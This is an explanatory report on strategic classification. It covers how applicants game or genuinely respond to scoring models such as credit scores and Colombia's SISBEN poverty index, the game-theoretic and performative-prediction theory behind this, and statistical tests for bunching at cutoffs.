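# Strategic classification: how people adapt to decision models, and how to tell gaming from genuine change

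## Why the inputs to a decision model change

Strategic classification is the study of model-based decisions about people who can react to those decisions. A model that sorts loan applicants, benefit claims or online posts uses recorded facts, and people who know or guess which facts count have a reason to change them. Computer scientists have worked on the problem under this name since about 2016, and economists have worried about it in other settings since the 1970s.

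A hypothetical lender scores each applicant between 300 and 850 and makes the loan if the score is at least 600. The score goes up with years of credit history and down with missed payments and card utilization, which is the share of a person's card limits that they have borrowed. For some years the lender keeps these factors secret. Then a consumer website works them out and publishes them. Over the following year, the average score of the lender's applicants rises from 640 to 655, although the lender has not changed the model.

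A *feature* is a recorded fact about a person that the model takes as input, such as card utilization. The lender's *decision rule* is the function that turns a person's features into a decision, here "approve if the score is at least 600". The 15-point rise comes from an *input shift*, any change over time in the distribution of the features a deployed model receives. To measure a shift, the lender needs a *baseline*, a reference distribution of inputs and outcomes. Here the baseline is the applications from before the website's article and the record of who repaid.

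*Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* (Gamba and Hennessy, 2024) studies a lender much like this one. Its baseline is data on an earlier group of borrowers who faced no default-prediction model and so had no reason to alter anything. Few real lenders could assemble such data today, since their past borrowers were subject to credit scores too.

The timing makes it tempting to blame the article for the rise. That may be right, but several quite different things could have happened.

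### Two questions about a shift

When the inputs to a decision model change, we can ask whether people reacted to the model or something in the outside world caused the change. We can also ask whether the people themselves changed or only their records did. The two answers are independent, so there are four combinations.

| | The people changed | Only the records changed |
|---|---|---|
| **The model caused it** | Improvement: applicants pay down card debt because the score counts it | Gaming: applicants move card debt to a relative until the loan comes through |
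| **The outside world caused it** | Economic shock: households spend less and pay off their cards | New reporting rule: card companies start to report credit limits they used to leave out |

Each of these can produce the same entry in the lender's data. Suppose an applicant's card utilization drops from 60% to 20%. She may have read the article and paid down her debt by living on less for a year. She may have read it and borrowed from her brother to pay down the card a week before applying, planning to run the balance up again afterwards. She may never have read it, and have paid down the card because a lockdown left her little to spend money on. Or she may owe the same amount as before, while her card company has begun to report a limit three times as high as the credit bureau had assumed.

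*Improvement* means changing a feature because the model uses it, in a way that also changes the quality the model is meant to predict, here the likelihood of repayment. *Gaming* means changing a feature for the same reason without changing that quality. *Genuine change* means that the people themselves have changed, whether because of the model or the outside world, and it covers the whole left-hand column of the table. A new reporting rule is neither gaming nor genuine change, and it involves no action by applicants.

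These definitions classify a response by its effects, regardless of motive. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) mention employers who reward punctuality in the hope of raising productivity, though they cite evidence against this link. Workers who respond by arriving on time have cheated nobody, but if their output stays the same, their response counts as gaming. The same could be true of the applicant who spent a year paying off her card, if low utilization was only a sign of a cautious temperament and did not itself help people repay. Miller and colleagues add that calling one response "gaming" and another "improvement" often implies a moral judgement, usually from the standpoint of whoever runs the system. This report uses "gaming" without that judgement.

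American credit scores show how hard it is to place a real shift in the table. FICO, the company behind the best-known US score, reported that the national average rose from 686 in October 2009 to 706 in April 2019. Its main explanation was the long economic recovery, which the table would class as a change in the outside world and in the people. It also pointed to wider access to scores. It cited research by economists at Yale, New York University and the University of Chicago, which found that borrowers who saw their own score were more likely to adopt better credit habits and raise it. That looks like improvement, though a higher score does not prove better repayment. Two further explanations concern only the records. Missed payments from the recession were old enough that the law required their removal, and the credit bureaus had changed how they reported debts in collection.

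FICO's list does not include gaming, and the company, which sells the score, emphatically denied the charge of "score inflation". Gamba and Hennessy quote Mark Zandi, chief economist at the research firm Moody's Analytics, who feared that people working so hard on their scores were "mucking with their relationship to the underlying credit risk". Marketplace's *Is the strong economy creating credit score inflation?* (2019) reported a different worry from his colleague Cris deRitis, that the strong economy might be masking risk, especially among people with low scores. On that view, people really had changed, but perhaps only while the economy stayed strong.

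Credit scores rose again in 2020, during mass unemployment. The Boston Fed's *Why did credit scores rise for households with low credit ratings when COVID-19 hit?* (2021) traced the rise to card utilization, which fell most among households with the lowest scores. In *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020*, Goodman, Li and colleagues (2021) found that the share of borrowers with subprime scores, which had been shrinking steadily for years, shrank faster after March 2020. They attributed the acceleration largely to the forbearance provisions of the CARES Act, the US pandemic relief law. Those provisions let many borrowers pause their payments and required lenders to keep reporting an account as current if it had been current when the pause began.

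So one study's explanation is that people owed less on their cards, and the other's is mostly a rule about what lenders may report. These explanations are compatible, and one law may have caused both changes. A paused mortgage payment also leaves a household with more cash, some of which may have gone toward its credit card. The same thing seems to have happened later in reverse. When FICO put the national average at 714, slightly lower than the year before, it gave the resumption of student-loan "repayment and reporting" as the main reason. Repayment affects what people can afford, and reporting affects what their files contain. Because any large shift probably has several causes, the four combinations are best used as a list of causes to look for.

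### When different people turn up

A shift can also arise because different people apply, even if no one's circumstances or records change. This is a *composition change*. Suppose half of the lender's applicants score 600 and half score 680, for an average of 640. If the second group grows to 69% of applicants, the average reaches 655, which is the entire rise the lender saw.

Either cause can bring this about. The article may have told people with low card balances that this lender would favor them, and discouraged people with high balances from applying. Or a rival that served careful borrowers may have closed. *Five-Year Credit Trends*, from Experian, one of the three big US credit bureaus, reports that the average score in Maine rose nine points between 2020 and 2025, partly because retirees, who tend to have high scores, moved in. No scoring model could plausibly have caused that migration.

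Records on individuals make it possible to separate newcomers from people who were scored throughout, as FICO did for the decade to 2019. More than 40 million people had left the scored population, some because they had stopped using credit and some because they had lost access to it. Their average score in 2009 was 660. More than 45 million people had joined, most of them young, and their average score in 2019 was 657. About 160 million people had scores at both dates, and their average rose from 694 to 723.

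By FICO's rounded figures, the people who left raised the average score by about 7 points and those who entered lowered it by about 14. FICO concluded that the two effects more or less cancelled out, but together they hid part of the rise among the people who stayed, which is why that group gained 29 points while the nation gained 20. Some of the 29-point gain would have appeared whatever the economy did, because everyone in the group was ten years older at the end, and older people with longer credit histories tend to score higher.

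### What a monitor does with the answer

A simple drift alarm, which compares recent inputs with the baseline, can show that the inputs have changed but not why. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) points out that a traditional detector cannot distinguish drift caused by the model's own predictions from drift that would have happened anyway. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) add that changes with different causes can look alike in the joint distribution of features and outcomes yet require quite different responses.

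The usual response to a shift in the inputs is to retrain the model on recent data. This is sensible if a new reporting rule caused the shift, because the model has to learn what the records now mean, and that meaning will probably last. Retraining works less well when gaming caused the shift. Suppose that 12% of borrowers at 60% utilization originally defaulted, compared with 4% of those at 20%. Now suppose that half of the applicants recorded at 20% are gamers who owe as much as before and still default at the 12% rate. The default rate among everyone recorded at 20% becomes 8%. A retrained model will predict that average correctly, but the lender will then charge every applicant at 20% for an 8% risk, including those whose low balances are real.

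Gamba and Hennessy prove a general version of this. Their lender first publishes the formula it estimated from clean data, then estimates it again from borrowers who have reacted to it. The second estimate has a lower starting score, a lower weight on the feature, or both, unless the feature never predicted repayment. Retraining does not always lose information, however. They also describe a case where the feature matters a great deal, each borrower can inflate it only by one fixed amount, and all of them do. The lender can then subtract that amount from everyone and predict as well as if nobody had manipulated anything. Information is lost when some borrowers inflate the feature, others do not, and the lender cannot tell who did.

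If a lender keeps retraining its model, under certain conditions the model eventually stops changing because it fits the data it brings about. But *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) notes that this model may not be the one with the lowest error when we account for people's reactions.

A lender can make a related mistake without retraining the model, by adopting recent inputs as the new baseline for monitoring. This stops the alarm, but the lender then measures every shift against a population that was already gaming. Further gaming therefore looks small, and if people stopped, their honest applications would look like a sudden decline in quality.

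Both mistakes are instances of an older idea. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", a remark now known as Goodhart's law. *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (2023), which he wrote with Christopher Hennessy, applies it to models whose inputs future applicants can manipulate at a cost. The Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas published in 1976, holds that relationships estimated under one policy are a poor guide to the effects of another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes.

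Someone who heeds these warnings may make the opposite mistake and treat every favourable shift as manipulation. Much of the early theory encouraged this. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical models as assuming that people's responses change their features but never their true outcomes. Miller and colleagues warn that classifiers built on such theory can be "unduly conservative" and harm the people they classify.

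Even a rise in defaults at a given score is weak evidence of gaming by itself. FICO, which has an obvious interest in the matter, correctly points out that the odds of repayment at any score also change with unemployment, house prices and lending standards. If a lender's borrowers with a score of 655 default more often than they used to, the cause may be gaming or a recession.

If the lender assumes that applicants are gaming the score, its simplest remedy is to raise the cutoff from 600 to 615 to cancel out the average rise. It then refuses an applicant who followed the published factors and raised her score from 590 to 605 by paying off real debt. It also refuses an applicant who had a score of 605 all along and never heard of the article.

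## The theory of people who respond to a known rule

If a lender raises its cutoff from 600 to 615 because the average score rose by 15 points, it is guessing how applicants behave. To set the cutoff well, it has to predict how much they will do to reach it.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) provides the standard model of that prediction. It opens with a school that learns that students do better when their parents own more books. If the school counts books when it admits students, parents can fill an attic with unread books. The model treats this as a game in three steps.

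1. The decision-maker publishes a decision rule f, which gives every set of features either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject).
2. Each person sees the rule and may change her features from x to y. This has a *manipulation cost*, c(x, y), which stands for the money, effort or risk involved.
3. The decision-maker applies the rule to the changed features. It gets the case right if its decision matches the correct answer for the features she started with.

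In the second step she picks her *best response*, the change of features that gives her the greatest benefit net of manipulation cost:

best response from x = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y)

Moving from −1 to +1 is worth 2 in these units. A person whom the rule would reject therefore finds the accepted features that cost least to adopt, and changes to them if that cost is below 2. Otherwise she keeps her current features, as does anyone the rule already accepts.

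Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg game*. One player, the leader, commits to a move, and the other, the follower, responds to it. The leader's best move, if the follower responds optimally, is the Stackelberg equilibrium. To find it, the decision-maker must judge each candidate rule on the features people would show under that rule, which may differ from their current features. Because the correct answer depends only on the original features, every response in this model is gaming. A separate theory deals with improvement.

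Researchers on spam filters had already used such games. Hardt and colleagues classify the early work of Dalvi and colleagues (2004) as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side wins the other loses. They consider this a poor fit for admissions, because a good college and a good student both gain when the college admits her. Brückner and Scheffer (2011) used a Stackelberg game instead. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) explains that this version has a single opponent who shifts all the data at once and incurs a penalty equal to the squared distance of the shift. In Hardt and colleagues' model, each person decides how to change her own features.

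### A cutoff within reach

Suppose approval is worth $500 to every applicant, and each point of credit score costs $10 to fake. The lender wants to lend to people whose true score, the one they would have without faking, is at least 600.

Nobody will pay more than $500, so nobody will fake more than 50 points. If the lender sets the cutoff at 600, everyone with a true score of 550 or more gets to 600, and the lender approves people between 550 and 599 whom it meant to refuse. (An applicant at exactly 550 breaks even. Hardt and colleagues assume that such a person stays put, but this example lets her move.)

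If the lender sets the cutoff at 650 instead, an applicant at 600 can reach it by spending $500, which is what approval is worth to her. One at 599 would have to spend $510, more than approval is worth. The lender now approves exactly the people it wants, but qualified applicants between 600 and 649 have to fake their scores to get loans. The applicant at 600 ends up no better off than if the lender had refused her.

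The cost in this example is *separable*, which means that it has the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

The first term depends only on the features a person ends up with, and the second only on the features she starts with. In the simplest case, both terms use the same function, which assigns a cost to each set of features, and changing from one set to another costs the difference. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra 50 books.

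With separable costs, the least costly acceptable features are the same for everyone, wherever they start. A rule therefore affects applicants only through the cost of those features. The decision-maker can replace any complicated rule with "accept all features that cost at least t", and the same people will get through, so the only remaining task is to find the best t. Hardt and colleagues take labelled examples, count how many each value of t would get wrong after people respond, and choose the value with the fewest errors. They prove that this method can get as close as desired to the best accuracy any rule could achieve against people who respond, with a manageable amount of data and computing time. This holds even if the pattern behind the correct answers is too hard for a computer to learn efficiently, because people's movements blur its fine detail.

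The guarantee is relative to the best achievable accuracy, which may still be poor if the features that predict repayment are easy to fake.

Separability is also a strong assumption. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that it makes changing between any two sets of features free in at least one direction. For example, suppose one applicant has ten years of credit history and high card utilization, and another has two years and low utilization. Under separable costs, one of them could take on the other's profile for free, which seems wrong. But Hardt and colleagues show that without separability, getting very close to the best rule is NP-hard in general, even when costs behave like ordinary distances, so an efficient method almost certainly does not exist.

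In a test on spam data, *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) found that a standard model's accuracy fell from 81% on unaltered messages to about 54% once the spammers could respond. Guessing would get 50%. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and report that it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the cost function was only roughly right. In both cases the researchers simulated the spammers' responses from an assumed cost function, so the results show how gaming could affect a classifier but are little evidence of how much gaming happens.

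### Who pays for accuracy

The move from 600 to 650 helped the lender and hurt qualified applicants. To see by how much, suppose there are ten applicants at every true score from 500 to 699, so that 1,000 are qualified and 1,000 are not.

| Cutoff | Unqualified applicants approved | Total that qualified applicants spend on faking | Average per qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 500 | $0 | $0 |
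| 625 | 250 | $32,500 | $32.50 |
| 650 | 0 | $127,500 | $127.50 |

Applicants as a whole spend $127,500 on faking at a cutoff of 600 too, but there the unqualified ones spend all of it.

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call the figure in the last column the *social burden*, the average cost that people who deserve a positive decision must bear to get one. They prove that the burden never falls as the cutoff rises, and that any cutoff more accurate than the one chosen by ignoring gaming imposes a higher burden. The Stackelberg equilibrium, which earlier work treated as the solution, has the highest burden of any cutoff worth considering.

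The proof assumes that it costs something to move to features that indicate a higher chance of repayment, and nothing to move to features that indicate a lower one. This assumption has the same weakness as separability, because it implies that a student could get a better test score at no cost by giving up her sports record, which is not possible in reality.

Milli and colleagues conclude that the right cutoff usually lies somewhere between the two extremes. In the table, a cutoff halfway between them removes half of the lender's mistakes and imposes only about a quarter of the full burden. They give the example of an organization that distributes aid after a disaster. If it ignores gaming, it wastes scarce supplies, and if it raises the cutoff to the most accurate level, people in desperate need have to do the most to prove their need.

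So far everyone has faced the same costs. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies two groups, one of which pays more to change its features. Suppose that faking a point costs $10 in group A and $20 in group B, so members of B can fake only 25 points. The perfect cutoff is still 650 for group A but 625 for group B, and the lender has to use one cutoff for both. At 650 it wrongly refuses members of B between 600 and 624. At 625 it wrongly approves members of A between 575 and 599. At 640 it makes both kinds of mistake.

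Hu and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The only mistakes any sensible rule makes are approving some unqualified people from the group with low costs and refusing some qualified people from the group with high costs. The proof covers a single score with costs of almost any shape, and many features with linear costs. Even a lender that knows everyone's costs exactly cannot avoid these mistakes if it must apply one rule to both groups.

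Hu and colleagues show that subsidizing the group with high costs, an obvious remedy, can make both groups worse off. Suppose our lender has chosen a cutoff of 625 because it minds refusing good borrowers more than making bad loans. A subsidy then halves group B's cost to $10 a point, the same as group A's. The lender can now raise the cutoff to 650 and make no mistakes, but nobody else gains. Members of A between 575 and 599 lose their approvals. In both groups, people between 600 and 649 pay more than before, except those at exactly 600 in group B, who still pay $500.

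Milli and colleagues find that groups can also bear unequal burdens when raising a score is equally hard for everyone. In a sample of 301,536 credit scores, black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Under the equal-difficulty assumption, each increase in the cutoff therefore adds more to the burden on creditworthy black borrowers than on creditworthy white borrowers. The scores are real, but the researchers assumed how hard it is to gain a point, which few studies, such as a field experiment in Kenya, have measured.

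### What happens when the lender keeps retraining

A lender that does not know what it costs to fake a point cannot calculate that 650 is the right cutoff. It might set the cutoff at 600, see who repays, and adjust.

In our example, the lender would find 510 people at exactly 600, of whom 500 are unqualified, while everyone above 600 is qualified. The cutoff that best fits these data is 601. Applicants then move to 601, where the lender again finds mostly unqualified people, so it raises the cutoff again. This continues until the cutoff reaches 625. The people at exactly 625 then have true scores from 575 to 625, and 260 of them are qualified and 250 are not. The lender stops there because, in its latest data, refusing them all would produce more mistakes than approving them. It still approves 250 unqualified people, all of whom a cutoff of 650 would exclude.

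*Performative Prediction*, by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), supplies general terms for the difference between 625 and 650. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcomes or features it is about. Let θ stand for the settings of a model, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that arises when the decision-maker uses that model. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss, or error, on a case Z, then its *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it brings about:

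PR(θ) = E ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk. In strategic classification, this is the same thing as the Stackelberg equilibrium, and in the example it is 650. A model θₛ is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data that θₛ itself brings about:

θₛ = the θ that minimises E ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θₛ)

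*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains stability as the property that a model's own data cannot refute its optimality. Retraining means choosing each new model to fit the data that the last one produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

If this process settles, it settles at a stable model. The lender's cutoff of 625 is stable, and so is every cutoff up to 650, as long as the lender changes the cutoff only when its data favor a change. Milli and colleagues prove a version of this, in which the cutoffs where neither side would want to change, given what the other is doing, form a range with the Stackelberg equilibrium at the top. They see this as a reason to favor the lower cutoffs, where the burden is smaller.

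Perdomo and colleagues also give conditions under which retraining works. These depend on ε, the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model; β, a limit on how quickly the slope of the loss can change; and γ, a minimum for how strongly the loss curves upward. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is less than γ/β, this factor is below one and retraining converges quickly to a single stable model. If L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. A lender whose applicants react only mildly to its model can therefore expect retraining to settle close to an optimal model.

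When these conditions fail, retraining may never settle. Suppose the outcome a model predicts is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever. The lender's cutoff also breaks the conditions, because an approval is all or nothing and its loss has no smooth slope. Retraining does settle in that example, but far from the optimum. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) develops methods that look for the optimal model directly.

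However, the optimal model is not necessarily better for everyone. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. They also analyse a simple coin-flip model, which we can apply to this bank. Suppose that risky borrowers default with probability ½ + μ + εθ and safe ones with probability ½ − μ − εθ, while the bank predicts ½ + θ and ½ − θ. Here μ is the real difference between the groups and ε is the effect of the prediction itself. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ is 0.2 and ε is 0.1, the stable model predicts that 72.2% of risky borrowers will default, and 72.2% do. The optimal model predicts 75%, and 72.5% do. Although the optimal model overstates how many risky borrowers will default, its average squared error is lower because it pushes them further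 toward default, which makes their behaviour easier to predict.

### Who leads and who follows

In both the Stackelberg game and this account of retraining, people are assumed to respond fully to each model before the next one arrives. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that whether this holds depends on who updates faster. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers adapt to it, and the company that runs the filter is the leader. But if the company retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, a spammer gains nothing by beating today's filter. Spammers then have to choose messages that will get through after the filter has reacted to them, which makes them the leaders and the company the follower.

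Zrnic and colleagues cite a case in which this seems to have happened. Drivers for ride-sharing companies sometimes agreed to log off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then logged back on.

"Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?" proves that a decision-maker that updates more slowly than people adapt ends up at the usual Stackelberg equilibrium, where the decision-maker leads. If it updates much faster than people adapt, it ends up at the equilibrium where people lead. The paper also proves that for logistic regression, a common way to estimate probabilities from features, both sides prefer the equilibrium where people lead if gaming doesn't change the true outcomes. One plausible reason is that people have less to gain by inflating a feature if they expect the model to discount it almost at once.

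This result describes the whole population's behavior as a single combined action. A single loan applicant has almost no effect on the next version of the model, so she has no reason to hold back for fear of changing it. The drivers had to coordinate to move the price. The finding therefore seems more relevant to organized groups, or to a few large players, than to thousands of borrowers acting separately.

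### Unknown costs and complicated models

Dong and colleagues ask what a decision-maker can do if it knows neither people's costs nor their true features. In their model people arrive one at a time, and each may have different costs. The decision-maker posts a linear rule, which adds up the features with a weight on each. It sees only the features that the person chooses to show, and afterwards it learns the correct answer. They measure success by *Stackelberg regret*, which compares the decision-maker's total loss with that of the best fixed rule in hindsight:

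regret = Σ loss(βₜ, x̂ₜ(βₜ)) − min over β of Σ loss(β, x̂ₜ(β))

Here βₜ is the rule posted in round t, and x̂ₜ(β) is what the person in that round would have shown if the rule had been β. The second sum accounts for how people would have responded to a different rule. Dong and colleagues give an efficient method whose average regret per round shrinks toward zero, so in the long run the decision-maker does almost as well as if it had known the best fixed rule from the start.

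The method works only if the cost of a change depends on its size and direction and grows faster than in proportion to its size, as squared distance does. A flat cost of $10 per point does not qualify, because a person's benefit in this model also rises steadily with her score. If a point were worth more than $10 to her, she would want to fake points without limit. The method must also receive the correct answer in every round. A spam filter may be able to get it, but a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

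Dong and colleagues also drop the assumption that everyone games the rule. In their model, spammers alter their messages but honest senders do not. They point out that a rule designed for a world where everyone games may be accurate only if honest people game it too. The cutoff of 650, for example, works only if qualified applicants fake their scores.

Most of this work concerns linear rules, since a person's best response to one is often easy to calculate. With a squared-distance cost, she takes the shortest path to the boundary. A neural network's boundary can bend in complicated ways, so the nearest acceptable point may be very hard to find. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the theory of retraining to such models by letting the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its internal settings. It does not calculate best responses.

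Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, approximate a person's best response by searching for the lowest-cost change that gets her accepted and costs less than acceptance is worth to her. Their algorithm starts from her current features and adjusts them step by step to reduce the cost, while raising a penalty for as long as either condition fails. If the search doesn't meet both conditions, she keeps her current features. The method is guaranteed to find the best response only if the model and the cost function are convex, so that any local minimum is also the global one. For a typical neural network, it may find a change that costs more than necessary, or fail to find one that exists.

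Nobody can check such an approximation against the true best response when that response is unknown. Geary and colleagues get around this by comparing only methods that never report a successful change where a perfectly calculating person would not make one. Among these methods, the one that finds more people who could game the model must agree better with the truth, and the real number is at least as high as the number it finds. They also use their approximation in training, so that each adjustment to the model takes into account how it would change people's responses. They report better accuracy against strategic behaviour on several standard datasets.

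This makes the theory usable for the kind of model many organizations now deploy. It also makes it harder to believe the theory's assumption that people find their best response. If researchers with full access to a neural network can only approximate the best response to it, an applicant who has never seen the network will find that response only by luck.

### What people actually know

We can see how much this assumption matters by supposing that only some applicants know how to fake a score. At a cutoff of 600, the lender wrongly approves 500 people if everyone fakes and nobody if no one does. At 650, it makes no mistakes if everyone fakes, but wrongly refuses 500 qualified people if no one does. When fewer than half of applicants fake, the lender therefore makes fewer mistakes by ignoring gaming and using 600 than by preparing for it fully and using 650. At 625, it makes 250 mistakes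 whatever share of applicants fake, though the mix of wrong approvals and wrong refusals changes.

Milli and colleagues accept that real people are unlikely to play best responses, and that knowledge of a rule spreads gradually. They mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's recommendations. They suggest raising the cutoff slowly as people learn.

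People may also respond to a rule they have only imagined. Across 12 studies, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025, *AI assessment changes human behavior*) told 13,342 participants that either an AI or a human would assess them. In the main experiments, they did not say what the assessor was looking for. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college and rated how they would approach a task on 1-to-7 scales. Those who expected an AI assessor described themselves as more analytical than those who expected a human (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). They also believed much more strongly that their assessor would prioritize analytical qualities (5.79 against 4.19).

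These participants had nothing to gain, but in a later study, researchers told 1,789 people that a ranking task would decide whether they joined a pool for paid work in research studies. Participants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, from most to least descriptive of themselves. The researchers added up the ranks of the four analytical attributes, so totals could range from 10 for the most analytical order to 26 for the least. The median was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to judge them and 18 for those who expected a person.

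Another study included a group that nobody was going to assess. Such a group provides a *comparison source*, meaning data on the same population gathered where nobody gains by changing their answers. People in this group rated themselves at 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for people who expected an AI. So people adjusted their answers for a human too, but by less than half as much as for an AI.

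The researchers then asked whether this would change who gets a job. They calculated that if an employer selected only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would be selected under AI assessment but not under human assessment. This figure needs some caution because the researchers chose the threshold themselves, although other thresholds gave similar patterns. Some people may also have passed the threshold only because their answers varied a little from day to day.

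The effects in these studies are mostly small to moderate, and nearly all the participants came from an online panel. The one field test, with 278 freelancers applying for a real event-planning job, found a similar difference (4.41 against 4.02), but the researchers could not guarantee random assignment. Still, the results are consistent across designs, so the general finding that people change their answers for an AI is hard to dismiss.

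Beliefs about the AI seem to explain much of this. In one experiment, some participants wrote down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, and then ranked themselves much as people did for a human judge. In another, some participants explained why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition, and then presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people who expected a human. In both experiments, people who expected an algorithm but did no writing exercise presented themselves as more analytical. So changing what people believe about an assessor may be enough to change their answers, even if the announced assessor stays the same.

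This complicates the idea that gaming is a response to the features a model uses. If an employer's model gives no weight to analytical language, applicants who add it are responding to the model but gain nothing, and the employer's monitor will still record a shift. The theory predicts no shift in this case, because a person who knew the rule would not spend effort changing a feature that did not count.

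## Colombia's poverty index and the households just below the cutoff

The freelancers and college applicants in those studies had to guess how an algorithm worked. In Colombia in the 1990s, local officials collected data for a national poverty index for several years with little knowledge of its formula, and then the government gave it to them. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) examines how the scores changed. An earlier draft (Camacho and Conover, 2010) describes the data most fully, but a few of its estimates shrank before publication.

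The index, known as SISBEN, ran from 0 for the poorest families to 100 for the least poor. An urban family that scored 47 or less qualified for subsidized health insurance. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the computer program that calculated the score. Municipalities decided when to send interviewers door to door and processed the answers. Most households had only one interview. The urban data cover about 18 million people in poorer neighborhoods between 1994 and 2003, roughly 40% of the country's population.

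The score was a weighted sum of answers to about 24 questions. The web appendix to Camacho and Conover's published article lists every weight. A cement floor, for example, added 3.70 points and a dirt floor added none. A family with up to three basic appliances scored 2.14 points more than a family with none, so a family at 49 whose only basic appliance was a refrigerator could qualify by moving it to a neighbor's house before the interview. There were stories of people hiding possessions this way and of families borrowing each other's children, which could also lower the score.

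### From extra interviews to altered answers

At first, many people believed that an interview was enough to get benefits. The number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections, especially before the 1997 election. A mayor who sent out interviewers shortly before a vote gave people something they wanted without having to falsify anything. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt. Mayors could not serve two terms in a row, but they could help their party or run for another office.

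Some time after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. In 1998, the distribution of scores showed a sharp drop at exactly 47, the cutoff, with many more families just below it than just above. Camacho and Conover estimated the size of this drop for each year, where zero means no drop. The estimates from 1994 to 1997 were statistically indistinguishable from zero, with 1997 at 0.024. The estimate rose to 0.868 in 1998, peaked at 1.683 in 2001, and was still 1.547 in 2003. After 1998, the spikes in interviews before elections were no longer obvious.

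The draft explains the switch with a simple model. A mayor can win votes by holding interviews before an election, which helps people who truly qualify, or by lowering the scores of people who don't. Let n be the fraction of all interviews that the mayor holds before the election, and p the fraction of people above the cutoff whose scores the mayor lowers. F is the share of people at or below the cutoff, and η and c measure how steeply the costs of interviews and of cheating rise. At the mayor's best choice,

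p / n = (η / c) × (1 − F) / F

About half of the people in a 1993 survey scored below 47, so the last term is close to one and the ratio is roughly η/c. Releasing the formula lowered c, because officials no longer had to guess which answers would bring a family under the cutoff. If c halves, the ratio of cheating to interviews doubles.

The timing fits this explanation, but over the same years people also gradually learned that they needed a low score and not just an interview, which gave mayors a stronger reason to lower scores. Camacho and Conover compare years, not municipalities with and without the formula, so the timing alone cannot separate the two causes. Still, the drop went from nothing to more than half of its eventual peak in a single year, which looks more like the effect of a pamphlet than of slowly spreading public knowledge.

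### How to test for a break

Economists call this pattern *bunching*, an excess of cases just on the favorable side of a cutoff, usually with a gap on the other side. The standard test for it comes from McCrary's *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2007). He imagines a doctor who randomly assigns heart patients to two waiting rooms and plans to give a drug to everyone in room A and a placebo to everyone in room B. If some patients find out, they will move to room A, and we can detect this without knowing who moved, because room A will be crowded.

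McCrary designed the test for researchers who use a cutoff to measure a program's effects. They compare people just above and just below the cutoff, as if chance had decided who qualified. If people can choose their side, the comparison fails. Researchers can also use the test just to detect gaming.

The invented counts below show how it works. Each column has 8,000 people with scores between 44 and 51.

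| Score | People before the formula's release | People after the release |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 1,070 | 1,120 |
| 45 | 1,050 | 1,200 |
| 46 | 1,030 | 1,280 |
| 47 (last score that qualifies) | 1,010 | 1,360 |
| 48 | 990 | 715 |
| 49 | 970 | 745 |
| 50 | 950 | 775 |
| 51 | 930 | 805 |

The researcher first counts the people in narrow bins, making sure that no bin straddles the cutoff. The next step is to fit a line to the counts on each side separately, with the most weight on the bins nearest the cutoff. (A single curve through all the bins would smooth away the very break the test is looking for.) Each line gives an estimate of the height of the distribution at the cutoff, and the test compares their logarithms:

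θ = ln(height just above the cutoff) − ln(height just below it)

Before the release, both lines reach 1,000 at the boundary between 47 and 48, so θ is 0. After it, the line from below reaches 1,400 and the line from above reaches 700, so θ is ln 700 − ln 1,400, or −0.69, meaning there are half as many people just above the cutoff as just below it. Finally, the researcher compares θ with its standard error to see whether chance could explain the gap. If the counts were a hundredth as large, chance might well produce a similar gap.

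The change in the table is the same as if 800 people had moved from above the cutoff to below it, with 600 of them ending up at 46 or 47. The theory predicts this clustering just below the cutoff when lowering a score by each extra point takes effort or money.

### Other explanations for the break

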